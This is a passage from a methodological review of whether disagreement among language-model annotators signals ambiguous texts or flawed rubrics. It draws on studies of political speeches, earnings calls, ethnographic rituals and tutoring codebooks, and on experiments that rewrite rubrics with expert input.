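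Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, about 11 for each codebook. Each worker labelled 20 texts, again the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. Disagreement among the workers, calculated with the same formula, averaged 0.242 on the texts where the models agreed most and 0.379 on those where they agreed least. It was also higher on texts where the three coders had disagreed (0.373) than on texts where they had agreed (0.272).

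These differences are smaller because the workers often disagreed even about easy texts. One worker in seven dissenting on every text would give a score of 0.242. The workers' average alpha with the three coders was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. On the texts that the specialists labelled, the workers agreed no less about the disputed set (66%) than about the easy one (60%). The test depends on careful readers because people who make many mistakes disagree even about clear items, which hides the ambiguous ones.

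### What a shared split can mean

Texts that have little to do with the question may explain part of the pattern. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were yes, so many of the texts were probably easy for both people and models to label no. The remaining texts are closer to the concept, and a model's peculiarities would show up there too. For example, a model that treats any mention of an election as political risk will make that mistake only on texts that mention elections, and some of those will be borderline for people too. Models can therefore disagree with each other on the same texts that people disagree on, but for different reasons.

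A researcher could check this by dropping the texts that everyone labelled no, then comparing the texts that everyone labelled yes with those that people disagreed about. If the models still disagreed more about the second group, easy noes could not be the explanation.

When models split on the same texts as people, the split also doesn't show whether the text or the rubric is at fault. In one ambiguous text that Nakamura and colleagues reproduce, a minister replying in the British parliament thanks a colleague for running an effective campaign. The codebook's author would have to decide whether routine courtesy counts as emotive rhetoric. In another, a speaker from the Maldives tells the United Nations that climate change threatens the country's survival. The codebook would have to specify whether a threat to survival is enough to make climate change a security issue. By contrast, a candidate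 in a laboratory election wrote that anyone who offered voters more would have to make a sacrifice, "which they won't". Only the candidate could say whether this was meant as an attack on the opponent.

After the codebook for one task was rewritten, both people and most of the models agreed more, which is stronger evidence that the original rubric was at fault. Longer texts divided people more, but none of the other general features tested, including rare words, hedging, negation and typing errors, was clearly associated with a split. Long texts may contain more conflicting evidence, or people may miss things in them.

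### Analysts and investors as a substitute for readers

Boustanifar and Mansouri reached a different conclusion about their 1,946 earnings calls. Nobody had scored the transcripts with the models' rubrics, so they looked for signs of human disagreement in what analysts and investors did after each call. They averaged the disagreement between models over all thirteen measures and tested whether it predicted five outcomes:

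- how much analysts' earnings forecasts for the next quarter differed
- how far the average forecast was from the actual earnings
- how unusually wide the gap was between the buying and selling prices of the company's shares
- how unusually heavy trading in the shares was
- how unusually variable the returns on the shares were

The last three cover the day of the call and the next trading day. After allowing for company size, the number of analysts and other differences between companies, disagreement between the models predicted none of the five outcomes. Three of the estimates were slightly negative, including the one for analysts' forecasts. How much analysts disagreed before a call strongly predicted how much they disagreed afterwards, so the models didn't fail here because analysts' disagreement is impossible to predict.

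Boustanifar and Mansouri take this to mean that the disagreement comes largely from the models rather than from unclear disclosure. But analysts and investors are a poor substitute for people applying the rubric to the text. They combine what managers say with accounts, industry news and their own forecasting methods, so they can disagree about a company whose managers spoke plainly. They can also agree about next quarter's earnings when managers were vague about something that won't affect those earnings. Forecast error and trading volume are especially weak evidence, because analysts can all make the same large error and heavy trading may only mean that a call contained important news.

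Averaging can also hide disagreement about a single measure. The seven models' scores for political risk on the Best Buy call ran from 0.00 to 0.75, but political risk is only one of the thirteen measures averaged into the call's disagreement score. The others include teamwork, respect and the ratio of specific expressions, which the models calculated badly. Even if analysts had been just as divided about the tariffs, the average might not have revealed it.

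The models also had different tasks in the two studies. Nakamura and colleagues asked for a yes or no, mostly about single passages, while Boustanifar and Mansouri asked for a score summarizing management's answers, which averaged about 3,900 words per call. Two models can identify the same passages in a long transcript and still combine them differently. The earnings-call study also used older and cheaper models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which may have made errors that no human reader would share, although the political science study also included several small models.

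The studies are therefore compatible. One found that models and people tend to split on the same texts when they apply the same rubric, while the other found that models' disagreement over thirteen rubrics doesn't predict disagreement about a company's shares or earnings. A proper test on earnings calls would compare trained readers' disagreement with the models' on each measure separately.

### Where people agree and models do not

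An anthropology study provides clearer evidence against the models. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. One task was to say whether a ritual included each of six kinds of synchronized behaviour. Synchronous singing, for example, meant "two or more people singing the same melody and rhythm in unison". Two expert coders independently labelled every text, using the same short definitions as the models.

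The coders agreed almost perfectly about synchronous singing, with a kappa of 0.92. The models did much worse against the coders' final labels. Their average F1 score was 0.57, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.75. The F1 score combines how many of the real cases a model finds with how many of its yes labels are right:

F1 = 2 × correct yeses / (2 × correct yeses + false yeses + missed yeses)

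F1 equals the first fraction in Artstein and Poesio's formula for kappa, δ / (δ + ε). When few texts report a behaviour, the second fraction is small, so F1 is only slightly higher than kappa. Comparing 0.75 with 0.92 is therefore reasonable, and any bias favours the model.

Goodall and colleagues do not report how well the models agreed with one another about singing alone. The models' F1 scores against the same labels differed, so they cannot all have given the same answers. Across all six behaviours, the average kappa was 0.23 between models and 0.57 between people.

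These averages make the stronger models look worse than they are. One of the seven, Llama 3.2, has only three billion parameters and reported almost every behaviour as present in almost every text. Another, Perplexity Sonar, could search the web but received only the ritual's name and source details, not the description. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that a capable model had trouble with a question that people found easy.

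The other behaviours show that the causes can vary within one study. For synchronous dancing, the coders' kappa was 0.79 and the best model's F1 was also 0.79. For synchronized movement other than marching or dancing, the coders' kappa was only 0.25, so people also had trouble with the definition or the texts. Overall, models did better on behaviours where people agreed more (a correlation of 0.61).

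Even the result for singing doesn't rule out a problem with the rubric. If a description says only that the villagers sang together, coders who know the ethnographic literature may assume that they sang the same melody, while some models require the text to state this and others don't. The coders would then agree because they share knowledge that the definition leaves out. Having people from outside the field label the same texts would help test this. If they also disagree, the written definition depends on knowledge that it should have supplied.

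### Difficulty that isn't disagreement

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* seems at first to show that people and models usually find different items hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues compared scores from eight people with scores from 17 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters. Both groups rated 1,600 summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each group's scores. They then calculated what they call residual hardness, the average distance between the scores a summary received and the scores that the fitted model expected:

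hardness = (1/R) × Σ |actual score − expected score|

Here R is the number of raters in the group, and the calculation is separate for each summary and each of the four qualities. The two groups' estimates of how good the summaries were had a correlation of 0.37. Their estimates of hardness had a correlation of only 0.15 across the 6,400 combinations of summary and quality. When the comparison was restricted to three expert raters and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for how good the summaries were but was still only 0.09 for hardness.

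The mismatch was greatest for consistency and coherence. Cong and colleagues counted a rating as hard for a group of raters if its hardness was above that group's median. For consistency, 75% of ratings were hard for the models and 51% for the people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the people. Consistency requires checking a summary's facts against the article, which small models may do badly. People may find coherence harder because it depends more on taste.

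Residual hardness can be high even when raters agree completely. The fitted model gives each summary a single level of quality across all four dimensions. Suppose every rater gives a well-written but inaccurate summary 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. The model predicts scores somewhere in between, so both ratings look hard. Cong and colleagues warn against treating hardness as a measure of ambiguity, since it can also reflect a poor fit between the statistical model and the scores.

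The low correlation therefore doesn't undermine the political science results. To use these ratings for the human-comparison test, a researcher would measure how much scores for each quality vary among the models and among the expert raters. If the models disagreed about a summary's consistency but the expert raters didn't, the models may well have made errors.

### Whether confidence separates ambiguity from error

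It would be faster to rely on the models' own confidence than to recruit careful people. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, argues that this confidence can at least rule out ambiguity, because capable models should recognize a truly ambiguous case and hedge in similar ways. On this view, models that confidently contradict each other are making mistakes.

Rhodes asked four models whether a program could check a requirement or whether someone would have to use judgment. A rule that a company must keep its logs for 24 months is easy to check, while a rule that disclosures must be "adequate" calls for judgment. On obvious cases, kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 requirements from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.50.

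According to Rhodes, genuine ambiguity would make all the models hedge, about equally across the requirements and regardless of wording. Instead, the models gave opposite labels, disagreed mainly about the regulations, and often changed their answers when the wording changed. Claude Opus changed 33% of its labels on borderline requirements and 5% on clear ones, while GPT-4o changed 44% and 7%.

None of the three predictions holds up well. The instructions required each model to choose one of two labels without hedging, so shared hedging could not have appeared. There is also no reason to expect ambiguity to be spread evenly. In the political science tasks, it was concentrated in the texts that divided people. When Nakamura and colleagues tried 64 versions of each prompt on seven open-weight models, six of the models varied their labels significantly more on those texts. An ambiguous item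 would therefore also produce answers that change with the wording.

The pattern of labels suggests a gap in the rubric. Of the 231 requirements, GPT-4o judged 41 checkable by a program and Llama-3.1-70B judged 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's 41. The two models apparently had a similar idea of which requirements came closest to being checkable but set different thresholds. A definition that didn't specify the threshold would allow this. Llama was not consistently more lenient, though. On 73 rules for a lending agent, GPT-4o accepted 62 and Llama 48, again with almost complete overlap.

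Rhodes also compared the models with a person who had labelled 53 of the FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. But one person's labels cannot show whether people would disagree with each other. If three compliance experts agreed on the rules on which the models disagreed, the case for blaming the models would be much stronger.

The earnings-call study let models express doubt by rating their confidence from 0 to 1, but about 30% of the ratings were exactly 0.80, and more than four fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. Two models agreed slightly less when both were relatively confident, and less still when both reported a confidence of at least 0.8, with an average rank correlation of 0.46. A model's confidence was also almost uncorrelated (−0.08) with how far its score was from the average of the seven models.

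Part of the drop in agreement may come from how the calls were selected. For political and climate risk, the models were most confident about calls they scored 0, and calls with nearly identical scores are hard to rank. Even so, the confidence ratings did not identify a set of scores on which the models agreed.

Models that report a confidence of about 0.80 almost regardless of the text will confidently contradict each other on ambiguous items too, so confident contradiction doesn't rule out ambiguity. A model can also report high confidence in its score under one interpretation of the rubric without taking other interpretations into account. No people scored the calls in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, so it can't show which of the models' disagreements involved ambiguity, and its results don't prove Rhodes wrong about the regulations. The results do show that high stated confidence is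 weak evidence that a rubric is clear.

A model's consistency across repeated answers is sometimes more useful than its stated confidence. Goodall and colleagues had four models each label the ritual texts ten times. When more than 90% of a model's answers matched, its most common answer was right 81% of the time, compared with 68% when no more than half matched. The relationship was clearest for the larger models and absent for Llama 3.2.

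Nakamura and colleagues found similar differences when they ran seven models ten times on every text. GPT-OSS-20B changed its label at least once on 41% of the texts people disagreed on, but on 11% of the texts they agreed on. Gemma 3-27B changed its label on 2% of the texts people disagreed on and 1% of the others. A researcher who relied on repeated runs of Gemma would have missed almost all the texts that careful people disagreed on.

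## Rewriting the rubric to see whether disagreement falls

Comparing models with people shows which items are hard to label, but not whether the rubric's wording makes them hard. To test that more directly, the researcher can rewrite the rule that seems to cause the trouble and measure disagreement again with the same items and models. For example, if two models disagree about ten company reports that mention an election in passing, the researcher can add a rule that passing mentions don't count as political risk. If the models then agree on those reports, the missing rule was probably part of the problem.

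In He and colleagues' comparison of rules for AI to statutes, rewriting a rubric corresponds to amending a statute. If nothing else changes, comparing how much models' verdicts vary before and after the amendment can show that the variation comes from the rule, which a single measurement cannot do.

### Keeping everything else the same

Models vary from run to run, so each one should label every item several times under each version of the rubric. Suppose that one model answers yes to an item with probability p and another with probability q. Single runs of the two models disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same model disagree, on average across the two models, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first gives

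disagreement between models − disagreement within models = (p − q)²

This removes the noise and leaves the systematic difference. For example, if both models answer yes 60% of the time under the old rubric and 95% of the time under the new one, disagreement falls from 48% to 9.5%. The new rubric has made each model's answers more consistent, but it hasn't reduced the systematic difference between the models, which was zero under both rubrics. That may still be an improvement, since an ambiguous rule can make a model's answers unstable. A researcher should report both the raw disagreement and the systematic difference.

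A rewritten rubric is usually longer than the old one, and models might respond to the extra text whatever it contains. A third version can control for this by adding a similar amount of text that doesn't help to decide the disputed cases, such as background on the study. Suppose several models gave these results:

| Rubric | Different models disagree | A model disagrees with itself | Difference |
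|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Longer, with no new rule | 19% | 8% | 11 points |
| New rule | 12% | 7% | 5 points |

The new rule reduced systematic disagreement by seven points, of which extra length explains one.

The 64 prompt versions in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* come close to this control. Including explicit classification rules of about ten words each raised the models' agreement with people by about 3.1 percentage points. Including several sentences describing the original article and its data raised it by only 0.3 points. Extra text alone therefore seems to have little effect on agreement, at least for the seven open-weight models in that experiment.

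The researcher should run every version of the rubric on the full set of items. Testing only the disputed items would exaggerate the improvement, because the models disagreed on some of them by chance and would disagree less on a second run with the old rubric. All the runs should take place in the same period, because commercial models can change between sessions. Using several model families helps show whether the new wording works generally or only for one developer's models.

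The final measurement should use items that nobody consulted while rewriting the rubric, since a rule written to settle ten known disputes may not settle the next ten. Nakamura and colleagues recommend testing each revision on further samples until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. This check is the same whether or not experts lead the revision.

People should label the items too, each randomly assigned to either the old rubric or the new one, because anyone who used both would remember the items. Subject experts can check validity by labeling a sample according to their own understanding of the construct before they see the new rules. If the models' labels agree more with one another under the new rubric but less with the experts' labels, the rewrite may have changed what the rubric measures.

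Kappa alone can mislead here because a new rule may change how common each label is. In the example of 100 company reports, the same number of disagreements gave a lower kappa when yes labels were rare. A rewrite that makes yes labels more common can therefore raise kappa without resolving any disagreements, so researchers should also report raw disagreement and the share of each label.

### A codebook for advice in Cold War crises

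Nakamura and colleagues tried revising the rubric for one of their 14 tasks. The texts came from officials who advised American presidents during Cold War crises. Raters decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics, such as its willingness to keep fighting, or about military matters, such as the movement of forces. Many texts combine the two. One memo discussed military aid passing through Zaire to rebels in Angola, and how Angola's leader might respond.

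Under the original codebook, alpha among the three coders was 0.27. After one of them wrote a more detailed version, all three labelled the same texts again and alpha rose to 0.64, just below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667. The original labels were split almost evenly between yes and no. If the new labels were too, raw agreement rose from 64% to about 82%.

Most of the recent models also agreed more with the three coders, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to apply longer instructions consistently. A researcher who tested only those two would have concluded that the revision had failed. These figures measure agreement with people, so they are only indirect evidence that the models disagreed less with one another.

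The coders had an advantage because they had seen the texts before and one of them had written the new codebook. The experiment with crowd workers avoids this problem. Nakamura and colleagues randomly assigned workers to the old or the new version, and both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Average disagreement, 2p(1 − p), fell from 0.42 to 0.29 (95% interval for the fall: 0.03 to 0.23), roughly the change from a 70–30 split to an 82–18 split on each text. Neither group had seen the texts before, so memory cannot explain the fall, and the old codebook must have caused some of the disagreement.

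It's less clear which change helped. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules for including and excluding texts, and guidance for mixed cases. But the two codebooks printed in their appendix have the same definition and rules, and both include the same remark that mixed texts "may be hard to code". The only visible addition in the new version is four worked examples, two political and two military. The printed old version is longer than the template for the other tasks allowed, so it may already contain part of the revision. Without a version that adds only the rules or only the examples, the experiment can't separate their effects.

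Some evidence suggests that the higher agreement did not come from a change of construct. Under the new codebook, the three coders disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another. If they had adopted a shared interpretation of their own, they would have agreed with one another more than with the original labels. The crowd workers' agreement with the three coders also rose, from 60% to 66%, but an increase that small could be due to chance.

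### Definitions for political parties

Adding definitions had a smaller effect in a study of political parties in the Middle East and North Africa. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had language models place parties on 16 scales from −10 to +10. One scale ran from state control of the economy to free markets, and another from weak to strong commitment to liberal democracy. In the first round, the models saw only descriptions of the two ends of each scale. A later round, in June 2026, added written definitions. The models scored the parties from memory.

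One model at first gave the Israeli party Likud +4 for liberal democracy because it treated holding elections as a commitment to liberal democracy. After a definition made clear that the scale also covered how a party uses power, the model gave Likud −3, closer to the other models' scores. The models had disagreed partly because the label didn't specify the standard.

Gara began with two models, Gemini and Grok. Across 187 combinations of party and scale, the average gap between their scores fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points when they received the definitions, and the correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. In a wider comparison of eight models on 204 combinations, the average gap between pairs of models fell from 2.43 to 2.12 points. This comparison excluded GPT because its scores from the round without definitions came back with identifiers that didn't match the right rows. Scores attached to the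 wrong parties would look like disagreement between models, so this error is worth checking for.

The average gap fell by only 13%, so missing definitions explain a small part of the original disagreement. Much of the remaining gap could come from the models, but some could come from faults in the definitions.

Gemini's and Grok's scores moved by an average of 1.79 points between rounds, and 19% moved by three points or more. Each model scored each combination only once per round, so some of this movement is probably noise. Noise is less of a problem when comparing the gaps between models, because it adds to the gap in both rounds.

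Gara uses the smaller gaps to answer the objection that a definition merely pushes models that follow instructions in some direction. Gara argues that an arbitrary push would move the scores without bringing them closer together. That rules out some kinds of push, but a definition that led every model towards the same wrong score would also narrow the gaps, so a shared rubric can itself create agreement. Gara acknowledges that the experiment cannot show whether the models converged on the correct answer or on an anchor that the definitions supplied.

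The study has no independent human labels to check the models' scores against. In a small pilot, one model scored parties from their documents instead of from memory. On the 117 combinations it had also scored from memory, the two sets of scores differed by an average of 3.7 points, about twice the average change that followed the definitions. The models may therefore agree on an impression of a party that its documents don't support.

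### An explicit rule that models carried out badly

A more explicit rubric can also increase disagreement. Boustanifar and Mansouri measured the specificity of executives' answers with two prompts. The first used the counting rule described earlier, which divides the number of concrete details by the number of words. The second listed the same seven kinds of detail but had the models give an overall score from 0 to 1, based on how common those details were. The same seven models applied both prompts to the same earnings calls.

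| | Overall judgment | Count divided by words |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between models | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Item component | 42.4% | 3.9% |
| Rater component | 15.0% | 68.3% |
| Residual | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| G | 0.875 | 0.492 |
| Φ | 0.838 | 0.219 |

Much of the disagreement on the counting rule came from bad word counts, so its correlation, the lowest of all thirteen measures, doesn't show that it was the more ambiguous of the two rubrics. According to its output, DeepSeek's model, for instance, estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. Using the true number of words raised the average correlation to 0.47.

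This correction also tests whether poor execution contributed to the disagreement. It keeps the rule but replaces a step the models did badly with a reliable calculation, so if disagreement then falls, poor execution was part of the cause. Some disagreement remained, because the models' counts of specific details had an average rank correlation of only 0.43.

The answer format may have contributed too. The prompt described the score as a number between 0.00 and 1.00. A conventional program calculated an average ratio of 0.013, with half of the calls between 0.011 and 0.016. A model that rounded its answer to two decimal places would have given most calls the same score. Recalculating the ratio from the counts also removes this rounding, so inaccurate word counts may not explain the whole rise from 0.23 to 0.47.

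The two prompts differed in more than explicitness, since one required an overall judgment and the other a calculation. The result also comes from older, inexpensive models. Agreement on the ratio reached 0.61 between the newer OpenAI and Google models, and their counts of specific details had a correlation of 0.75. The correlation between their ratios and the program's also rose, from 0.52 to 0.57 for OpenAI's model and from 0.44 to 0.65 for Google's. Because the program applies much the same counting rule, this suggests that the newer models follow the rule more accurately and don't merely share the same mistakes.

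### When disagreement does not fall

If a rewrite leaves disagreement unchanged, the old rubric may still have caused it. The new rubric may be just as unclear, or may clarify a point that wasn't causing the disagreement. If careful readers still disagree about the same items under the new rubric, the researcher should revise it again.

If the readers now agree but the models don't, the models may not be following the rule, or their reward profiles may still affect the labels. To test the first possibility, a researcher can write items whose answers are obvious under the new rule. A model that gets these wrong either hasn't understood the rule or can't apply it. If the models pass this test but one still gives higher scores to reports about elections and another to reports about tariffs, different weights are a better explanation. Fixing the weights in a formula would then be more useful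 than adding another definition.

An unchanged average can also hide changes, because a new rule may settle some disputes and start others. Nakamura and colleagues revised their codebook on climate security, which had listed threats to a country's existence as a borderline case without specifying how to label them. Under the revised version, such a threat counts if the speaker presents it as requiring urgent or emergency action. Raters no longer have to decide whether a threat to survival can ever count, but they must now decide what conveys urgency. The speaker from the Maldives who told the United Nations that climate change was already threatening the country's survival did not explicitly call for emergency measures in that passage, so raters could still disagree about it. Researchers should therefore count the disputes that disappear and the new ones, as well as the overall change.

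### Agreement at the expense of the construct

Raters can easily be made to agree by measuring something simpler. If a rubric defined political risk as the number of times "tariff" appears in a report, a program could apply it and get the same answer every time. But the rubric would miss a manager who worries at length about new import duties without using the word, and would count one who mentions that a tariff has ended.

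Nakamura and colleagues describe this as a tension between reliability and validity. Mechanical rules are easy to apply consistently but often lose part of the concept, while rules that leave more to the reader's judgment preserve the concept but produce more disagreement. They also warn against forcing unclear texts into one category. In the example of 100 company reports, both models labelled five reports yes and disagreed about ten. A rule that counts every doubtful report as no could make the models agree perfectly that 5% of the reports discuss political risk. But if either label was defensible for the ten disputed reports, the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

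Rewriting the rubric can also change a study's findings. The original research on climate security found that small island states were less likely than other countries to present climate change as a security issue. Their speakers often describe it as a threat to national survival. If the new codebook counts many of those speeches as about security, it could weaken or reverse the finding. Agreement between raters can't show which version is right, because that depends on what the researcher means by security.

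One of Gara's examples shows how a researcher might avoid this kind of loss. With the definitions in place, nine models scored Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew Syria's government and now rules the country, on whether it opposed or supported the regime. Five models gave it −9 or −10, and four gave it between +7 and +8. The models cited the same facts in their explanations, but some had scored the group's attitude to the government it overthrew and others its attitude to the one it now leads.

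Three language models then classified the causes of disagreement in the 22 most divided cases on this scale. They attributed 64% of it to differences of interpretation like this one, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. Gara argues that no sharper definition can remove differences of interpretation, because choosing which regime counts is a political judgment. That goes too far, because a definition could specify the government in power on the day of scoring, and the models would probably then agree much more. But that government would not be the right one to score in every study. Separate scales for the old and new regimes would remove the ambiguity and keep both meanings.

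The items whose labels change are the best place to look for a loss of validity. Subject experts can judge whether the old or new label for each item is closer to the construct, without knowing which rubric produced each label. In Gara's study, the large changes looked like corrections to the person who inspected them, but that person had also written the definitions.

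## Directing expert revision to disputed cases

Before rewriting a rubric, a researcher has to find its gaps, which may affect only a few items among thousands, and decide how to fill them. Disagreement between raters can help locate the gaps, and Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) used disagreement between online crowd workers this way in *Revolt*. They argued that people who commission labels often can't write complete guidelines in advance, even for seemingly simple concepts. Screening out careless workers doesn't help when honest workers interpret an incomplete guideline differently. Their system therefore grouped similar items that workers disagreed about, so that whoever had commissioned the labels could decide afterwards how to label each group.

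*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* applies this idea to language models and a detailed codebook. Two veteran mathematics teachers with doctorates in the learning sciences were defining 29 "tutoring moves", such as giving a hint or praising a student's method. With a "none" category added, the codebook had 30 possible labels for anything a tutor said. Six models from six developers used an early version from January 2026 to label 6,595 utterances that the experts had never seen.

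### Measuring disagreement about items and labels

The researchers measured disagreement about each utterance with normalized vote entropy:

D(u) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. The result is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when each chooses a different label. Suppose three models label an utterance "giving a hint", two label it "explaining a procedure" and one labels it "giving the answer". The shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so

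D(u) = (0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431) / 2.585 = 0.56

The measure comes from *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999). Argamon-Engelson and Dagan used it to choose which words people should label when training a program to recognize parts of speech. They divided by the logarithm of the number of models or the number of labels, whichever was smaller. The two versions are identical with six models and 30 labels, but on a yes-or-no question, six models that split evenly would score 1 on the older version and 0.39 on the newer one.

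Entropy also rises with the number of labels, so ranking items by entropy can put the wrong ones first. A 3–3 split between two labels scores 0.39, while a 4–1–1 split scores 0.48 even though most of the models agree. A researcher looking for an unclear boundary between two categories should therefore check items split evenly between two labels as well as those with the highest entropy.

To find the labels that caused the most trouble, the researchers averaged the entropy of the utterances on which models used each label, weighted by the number of votes:

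D(c) = Σ v(c,u) D(u) / Σ v(c,u)

Here v(c,u) is the number of models that gave label c to utterance u, and the sums run over all utterances. If "giving a hint" received three votes on the utterance above and all six votes on another, its score would be (3 × 0.56 + 6 × 0) / 9, or about 0.19.

"Revoicing" had the highest score, at 0.64, followed by "restating" at 0.60. *Tutor Move Taxonomy* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives draft definitions from the same project. A tutor who revoices says what the student said "in different ways", and one who restates says it "verbatim". These definitions don't specify which label applies when a tutor repeats a student's whole sentence but replaces one wrong word with the correct mathematical term.

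A high score doesn't prove that the definition is at fault, though. For 140 utterances, at least one of the six models chose "revoicing", but on average only 1.4 models chose it per utterance. An unclear definition could cause this, but so could one model that uses the label more freely than the others. Counting each model's votes separately would help distinguish the two.

### Three ways of asking experts

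The researchers had a seventh model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the codebook with three kinds of help from the experts. Each kind began with 12 labels, six per expert.

- Editing: GPT-5.6 Sol received each label's entry and up to 30 disputed utterances, along with the six models' labels and reasons, and proposed new text. The experts accepted, rejected or changed it.
- Answering questions: GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring ambiguities and wrote six questions about each label, such as what must be present for it to apply and how it differs from the label that models most often confused with it. The experts answered without seeing the utterances, and GPT-5.6 Sol used their answers to rewrite the entries.
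- Labelling with reasons: each expert labelled 60 disputed utterances and explained every choice without seeing the models' labels. The experts used 24 different labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote those 24 entries. Its instructions allowed it to take new rules only from the experts' reasons.

The original six models then applied each codebook to 4,032 other utterances, which the experts had labelled between January and July 2026 while revising the codebook themselves. In the table, accuracy is an average over eight ways of combining the six models' labels. The last column gives the F1 score for the ten most disputed labels, weighted by how common each label is.

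| Codebook | Entries open to revision | Average time per expert | Accuracy | F1, most disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | – | 53.4% | 0.295 |
| Model alone | 30 | – | 53.1% | 0.323 |
| Experts edited 12 entries, others unchanged | 12 | 53 minutes | 52.0% | 0.263 |
| Experts edited 12 entries, model rewrote the others | 30 | 53 minutes | 53.7% | 0.346 |
| Answers only | 12 | 179 minutes | 56.2% | 0.391 |
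| Answers and list of ambiguities | 12 | 179 minutes | 58.0% | 0.432 |
| The same, plus other labels the answers mentioned | 25 | 179 minutes | 60.5% | 0.526 |
| Labels with reasons | 24 | 169 minutes | 64.9% | 0.568 |
| Experts' own revision over six months | 30 | about 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.429 |

Editing the model's proposals made almost no difference, but labelling disputed cases and giving reasons produced a codebook that beat the experts' own by 7.1 percentage points. Some of this method's lead over the narrower question-and-answer versions came from revising more entries. When the answers could change 25 entries instead of 12, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 60.5%, still 4.4 points below the labelling method.

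The poor result for editing is harder to interpret because the experts edited the four most disputed labels, while the other two methods started from the next four. One expert also spent 26 minutes editing and changed 223 words, while the other spent 81 minutes and changed 1,293. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of how the experts gave their input.

The questions did seem to expose gaps. Both experts gave them the highest possible rating for revealing distinctions between labels that they hadn't considered, even though they had worked on the codebook for months.

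### Why the model needed the experts

When GPT-5.6 Sol revised the codebook alone, it had the disputed utterances and the models' reasons, but no indication of which side the experts would take. Its instructions were to draw borderline examples from utterances where most of the models had chosen the label in question, so the revision could turn the models' existing labeling tendencies into rules.

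The researchers had also tried having models settle disputes by discussion. The two experts had initially disagreed about 336 of 825 early utterances, then agreed on a label for each. Two copies of GPT-4o started from the experts' original labels for each disputed utterance and debated for up to ten rounds. They reached the experts' final label in 52.1% of cases, or about 59% of those in which they came to a decision. Choosing randomly between the two original labels would have been right half the time if the experts always settled on one of them. When each copy also received a persona based on one expert's doctoral thesis, the success rate fell to 47.6%.

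Automatic methods for improving prompts did no better. The researchers adapted two of them to work without expert labels by treating the answers on which models agreed as correct. On a separate set of 586 utterances, the revised codebooks were 48.7% and 51.2% accurate, compared with 55.0% for the initial codebook.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested more directly whether a model can find a gap without being able to fill it correctly. Five models from three developers scored texts using rubrics with separate criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the criteria that the five models disagreed about most and, for comparison, an equal number chosen at random from the rest of each rubric.

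For summaries of news articles, rewriting the disputed criteria raised alpha among the models by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the comparison version. Disagreement had therefore identified criteria whose wording affected the models. But the models' agreement with expert ratings did not improve. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, of medical conversations and everyday dialogue, rewriting disputed criteria raised alpha by only 0.003 and 0.007 more than rewriting other criteria did. A researcher who looked only at alpha for the summaries would have mistaken closer agreement among the models for a better rubric.

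Disagreement can thus show that the boundary between "revoicing" and "restating" needs to be clearer, but not where it should be. If the tutoring researchers want to study how tutors introduce mathematical vocabulary, replacing one wrong word is important and probably belongs under "revoicing". If they only want to know how often tutors echo their students, the replacement may not matter. Someone with authority over the construct has to make that choice.

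### Whether three hours can replace six months

The result doesn't show that three hours of expert work can replace six months. The two experts took part only after they had finished their own revision, and each estimated that they had spent about 300 hours on the wider project. They had also agreed on all the test labels. When they explained their choices for 60 utterances, they drew on what they had learned during those months. Experts new to the transcripts might have given vaguer or less consistent reasons.

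The order of the tasks may also have favoured labelling with reasons. Both experts edited proposals first, then answered questions, and labelled utterances last, with one to two weeks between tasks. One reported that their understanding of the labels grew and the quality of their responses changed as they worked.

The experts' codebook may have done worse partly because they wrote it for people, while a model wrote the others for models. Having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final codebook without changing its rules would test this. Some test labels may also contradict the final rules, because the experts kept each label they had agreed on even if they later changed the codebook. For 6.1% of the utterances, the experts had accepted more than one label, but the test counted only the first as correct.

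The narrower conclusion that experts who already know the task can pass on much of their knowledge by explaining difficult cases is better supported. This may work better than asking them to correct a model's draft, but the evidence for both claims comes from only two people and one project.

The experiment also had no group in which experts labelled randomly chosen utterances, and 120 labels with reasons might have improved the codebook even if the utterances had been chosen at random. Han and Kim's comparison with randomly chosen criteria doesn't test this, because no experts took part in their revision. In a direct test, experts would explain their labels for equal numbers of disputed and randomly chosen utterances, and researchers would compare the resulting codebooks.

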